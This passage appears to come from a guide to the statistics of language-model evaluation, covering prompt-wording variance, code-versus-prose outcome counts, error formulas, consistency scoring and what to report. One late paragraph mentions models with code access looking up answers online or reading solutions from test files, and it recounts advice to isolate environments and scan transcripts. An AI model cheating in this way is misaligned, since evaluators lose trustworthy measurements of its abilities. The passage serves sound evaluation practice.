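The two prompts differed slightly, with one stressing statistical significance and the other effect size, so the change in Gemini's list may have been reasonable. The experiment also used only one dataset. Claude's perfect agreement did not show that it was accurate. On a similar ranking task in the same study, its ten runs agreed completely but shared no genes with the reference list, and in another test it named 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

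Testers still need to run each prompt several times to tell the effect of wording from chance. Romanou and colleagues estimate that prompt changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's correctness, but they acknowledge that this is an upper limit because they ran each prompt once. NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, warns that outputs can vary even at temperature 0, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

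### What to record for each answer

Every answer falls into one of four groups: code right, code wrong, prose right or prose wrong. A tester who reports only the score and the code rate can miss a large difference between prompts, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

| Outcome | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, right | 40 | 20 |
| Code, wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Prose, right | 20 | 40 |
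| Prose, wrong | 30 | 10 |

Prompts A and B both give a score of 60% and a code rate of 50%. But the model's code is right 80% of the time under prompt A and 40% under prompt B, while its prose is right 40% of the time under A and 80% under B. The four counts of right and wrong answers in code and in prose are enough to split a score into code rate and accuracy. Evaluators should report these counts for each task and log them for each question, because switches from code to prose and from prose to code cancel out in the totals.

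Someone also has to read some of the programs to check whether they compute the answer or print a guess. A random sample of 100 gives the share that compute it to within about ten percentage points. An automatic checker can cover more programs once the tester has validated it.

The log should also separate wrong answers from harness failures, with labels such as "no answer found", "program crashed", "time limit reached" and "token limit reached". In their re-test of GSM-Symbolic, Długosz and colleagues recorded the type of error for every program that did not run. For prose, their software looked for a set closing phrase followed by a number and, if that failed, took the last number in the response. This fallback can pick up the wrong number, so answers extracted this way are worth checking by hand.

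The 2026 paper *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* is a good example of how to audit extraction. It reports that at most 1.65% of the replies were unreadable to the software in any one run with independent questions or shared prompts. The main result stayed the same when the analysis was repeated without the affected questions, and again when each unreadable reply was replaced by the question's average.

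A simpler check is to calculate the score twice, counting every unreadable answer first as wrong and then as right. When 1.65% of answers are unreadable, the two scores differ by 1.65 points. In Tong and colleagues' small test of Claude Opus 4.6 with Python, so many answers were missing that the score could be anything from 31% to 91%, too wide a range to be useful.

### The error in an average score

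Suppose a tester asks *N* questions under each of *P* wordings and averages the results. If the questions and wordings are random samples of the ones that matter, the variance of the average is roughly

σ_prompt²/*P* + σ_question²/*N*.

Here σ_prompt is the standard deviation of the model's average score across prompt wordings, and σ_question is the standard deviation of its scores across questions. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

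In an invented example, σ_prompt is 10 points, there are 300 questions and the model scores near 50%. Each answer scores 0 or 100, so σ_question is about 50 points. The standard error is √(100 + 2,500/300), or 10.4 points, with one wording and √(10 + 2,500/300), or 4.3 points, with ten.

Adding questions doesn't reduce the first term because all the questions share the same wording. A wording that lowers the model's average by eight points does so whether the tester asks 300 questions or 3,000. With one wording and 3,000 questions, the standard error in the example is still 10.0 points.

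A tester who ignored wording would report a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of 5.7 points either way. If scores under different wordings follow a normal distribution, this interval would contain the model's true average over all wordings only about 41% of the time. With 3,000 questions, the interval would shrink to 1.8 points either way and contain the true average 14% of the time. In Messing's simulations, too, intervals that ignore the prompt miss more often as the number of items grows.

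The formula also helps with planning. These designs all use 3,000 answers in the same example:

| Wordings | Questions | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,000 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 300 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 100 | 5.3 |

For a fixed number of answers, the error is smallest when the ratio of questions to wordings, *N*/*P*, equals σ_question²/σ_prompt², which is 25 here. If σ_prompt were only 2 points, the best ratio would be 625.

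Wording sometimes matters little. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Messing found average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompt variants, and all prompt-related terms together made up only 2.7% of the variance of the average. Adding questions helped more than adding wordings until no more questions were available. A small pilot with several wordings will show whether the same is true of another evaluation.

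### What the formula leaves out

Some prompts help on some questions and hurt on others. Messing's full formula has a term for this, divided by *N* × *P*, and another for randomness between runs, divided by the total number of answers. The short version includes both in σ_question, which matters once there are several wordings. If the model in the example always solves the same half of the questions, the standard error with ten wordings is 4.3 points, as calculated. If every answer is instead a coin toss, averaging over ten wordings also reduces that randomness, and the error is 3.3 points.

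The grouping of questions by task is a more serious problem here. Forcing GPT-4o to write code helped it count letters but hurt it on date questions. Testing another thousand date questions would not show how code affects a new task. For a claim about reasoning tasks in general, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues' experiment has 14 data points, one per task, however many questions each task contains.

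The wordings are rarely a random sample either. Ten paraphrases by one person probably resemble each other more than ten by different users would, and five wordings, each used in two places, are not ten independent prompts. With so few wordings, the estimate of σ_prompt is rough.

A mixed-effects model can handle several of these complications at once. It might take this form:

log-odds of a right answer = condition + question + wording + (question × wording).

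The condition, such as forced code, has a fixed effect that the tester wants to estimate. The other terms are random effects, whose values are assumed to be draws from a larger population. The tester can also add random effects for the task and for how the condition's effect varies between tasks.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends considering mixed-effects models. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the latter need wider intervals. In tests with 22 language models, the mixed-effects approach gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

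Mixed-effects models can also fail to fit. Długosz and colleagues had this problem and switched to resampling, drawing whole groups of related questions at random 2,000 times and refitting the model each time. Plain averages are usually enough for one language model tested on the same questions under every wording. A mixed-effects model is worth using when questions come in groups, some answers are missing, or the tester wants to compare several language models and conditions together.

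### Comparing two conditions

To compare code with prose, the tester should use the difference in score on each question. Suppose that out of 300 questions, a model solves 120 in both modes, 40 only in code, 20 only in prose and 120 in neither. Code is ahead by 6.7 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 4.1 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Using the question-by-question differences reduces the standard error to 2.6 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, at least for this pair of prompts.

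*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of score differences into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the answers. Separating them requires running the evaluation more than once.

The right interval also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) calculates intervals in several ways from the same kind of data. Treating each wording's average as one data point gives an interval that applies to new wordings of the same questions, while using each subject's average gives one that applies to new subjects with the same wordings. If a report gives only "a 95% interval", readers can't tell which kind it is.

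### Scoring consistency

Models can have the same average score on two tasks but be much more reliable on one of them, which matters to someone deciding whether to use them. NIST gives an example from Big-Bench-Hard, where a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid, but answered each question more consistently on the table problems.

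*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) builds consistency into the score. Its benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. One measure gives a model credit for a family if it succeeds on at least one of the four prompts, and the other only if it succeeds on all four. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right and succeeded at least once in every family, but they averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure. Among all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

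Part of this drop is arithmetic, because four independent attempts with a 97% chance of success each will all succeed 89% of the time. The best models' errors must be scattered across many families, which makes them hard for a user to anticipate. If the errors had all come from the same few families, the strict score would have stayed near 97%.

Kelly and colleagues' figures don't estimate how often models fail on everyday easy questions, because they kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once. They also tested single responses without external tools. But their scoring method would work well for testing the choice between code and prose. A tester could count a question as solved only if the model gets it right under every wording and in every run, and report the share of questions solved this way next to the average. Every model must get the same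 number of attempts, because more attempts lower the strict score.

### Choosing a summary for the purpose

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how much accurate summaries of the same experiment can differ. They asked models for short answers with an exact number of words, using six wordings of the requirement and three runs of each. Averaged over 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compliance was 49.5% for "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". The average over all six wordings was 42.5%, and the best wording reached 50.1%.

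A test of a product should resemble how the product is used. If a company writes one fixed prompt and users never change it, only that prompt matters, and extra test runs should go to more questions. If users write their own requests, the natural summary is the average score over a realistic mix of wordings. If a single failure has serious consequences, the score on the worst wording or the strict consistency score is more useful.

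To judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, testers need the best result they can elicit, with an interpreter and any other tools an attacker would have. NAAIMES recommends worst-case statistics for risk assessment, and for a dangerous capability the worst case for the public is the model's best performance. A low score under a default prompt is poor evidence of safety, as GPT-4o's results on the Game of 24 illustrate.

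The best of several scores is partly due to luck. If ten prompts were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 2.9 points, the highest score would be about 4.4 points too high on average, and the lowest would be too low by the same amount. NAAIMES therefore advises testers to choose prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. It suggests using a handful of questions for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. On a benchmark with 300 questions, the final test would have only 60 to 90, with a standard error of five to six points near a score of 50%. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a small benchmark may need a larger share for the final test.

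To rank models, the tester should give each one the same wordings, tools, time limits and number of attempts. Since the order can change with the prompt, the tester should rank the models under each wording and mark pairs whose order isn't stable as ties. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does much of this automatically from a spreadsheet with one row per answer. It adjusts the intervals for the number of comparisons and groups models that are statistically tied.

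### Cost, odd wordings and unequal tuning

Testing three conditions with ten prompts, 300 questions and three runs produces 27,000 answers for each model. Few evaluators can afford that for every test, and most don't need to. Messing's safety example suggests that the returns fall quickly. Using three prompts and three judging models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The complete design cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 5%. In that case, most of the gain came from the extra judges, which a benchmark with checkable answers doesn't need. Evaluators can save money by starting with about 30 questions under all ten prompts and repeating runs only for a subset. If changing the wording has little effect on accuracy or answer mode, three prompts may be enough for the main test.

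Unnatural prompts belong in a stress test. Hardly anyone would write "Avoid using any number of words other than eight", so a failure on it may have no practical importance. A tester who leaves such prompts out of the average will still find plenty of variation, because ordinary wordings also affect compliance. When Zhan and colleagues compared nine models, the wording "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%.

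*AlienBench* (2026), which scores models on how unusual their invented alien creatures are, takes the opposite approach. It tells testers to use its exact prompt and not to directly compare scores from different wordings. Using a fixed prompt makes results comparable over time, but they then apply only to that wording, which may suit some models better than others. Testers can include the standard prompt as one of their ten prompts and report its score separately.

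Tuning prompts for each model removes that disadvantage but creates another, since a tester may work harder on a favourite model. NAAIMES accepts tuning when the aim is to find out what a model can do, as long as the scoring stays the same and the tester documents every change. For a fair comparison, each model should also get the same number of attempts at a better prompt, on the same tuning questions. If the tester publishes the score from the common prompts beside the tuned score, readers can see how much the tuning contributed.

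### Official guidance and what to publish

NIST released a draft on benchmark tests of language models and agents in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The NAAIMES document, released in July, builds on the draft and gives more detail on elicitation. Both documents are voluntary. The NAAIMES advice is general and doesn't cover the choice between prose and code, so testers have to apply it to that choice themselves.

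A model that can run programs may look up the answers if it has internet access, or find the solutions in the test files if it can read them. NAAIMES recommends switching off internet access unless the task needs it, isolating the environment, and scanning transcripts for cheating. It also recommends doing small trial runs before the full test, and comparing the results with published scores to catch a faulty setup or a provider that serves a degraded version of the model.

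For an evaluation in which models may use code, a report should include:

- the full prompts, with the placement of every instruction, and the number of wordings and runs
- the model version, provider, temperature and reasoning effort
- the tools and code libraries, with time and token limits
- the rules for extracting and grading answers, and the share of answers they could not read
- the four outcome counts for each task and condition, and the share of a sample of programs that computed the answer
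- the uncertainty of each score, with a statement of whether it covers new questions, new wordings or both
- the prompts that the tester tried and rejected, if tuning took place.

Testers should publish complete logs with the report if the benchmark's owners allow it. If the logs would leak the questions, testers can release the outcome of each answer without its text, so others can still recalculate the scores and their uncertainty.
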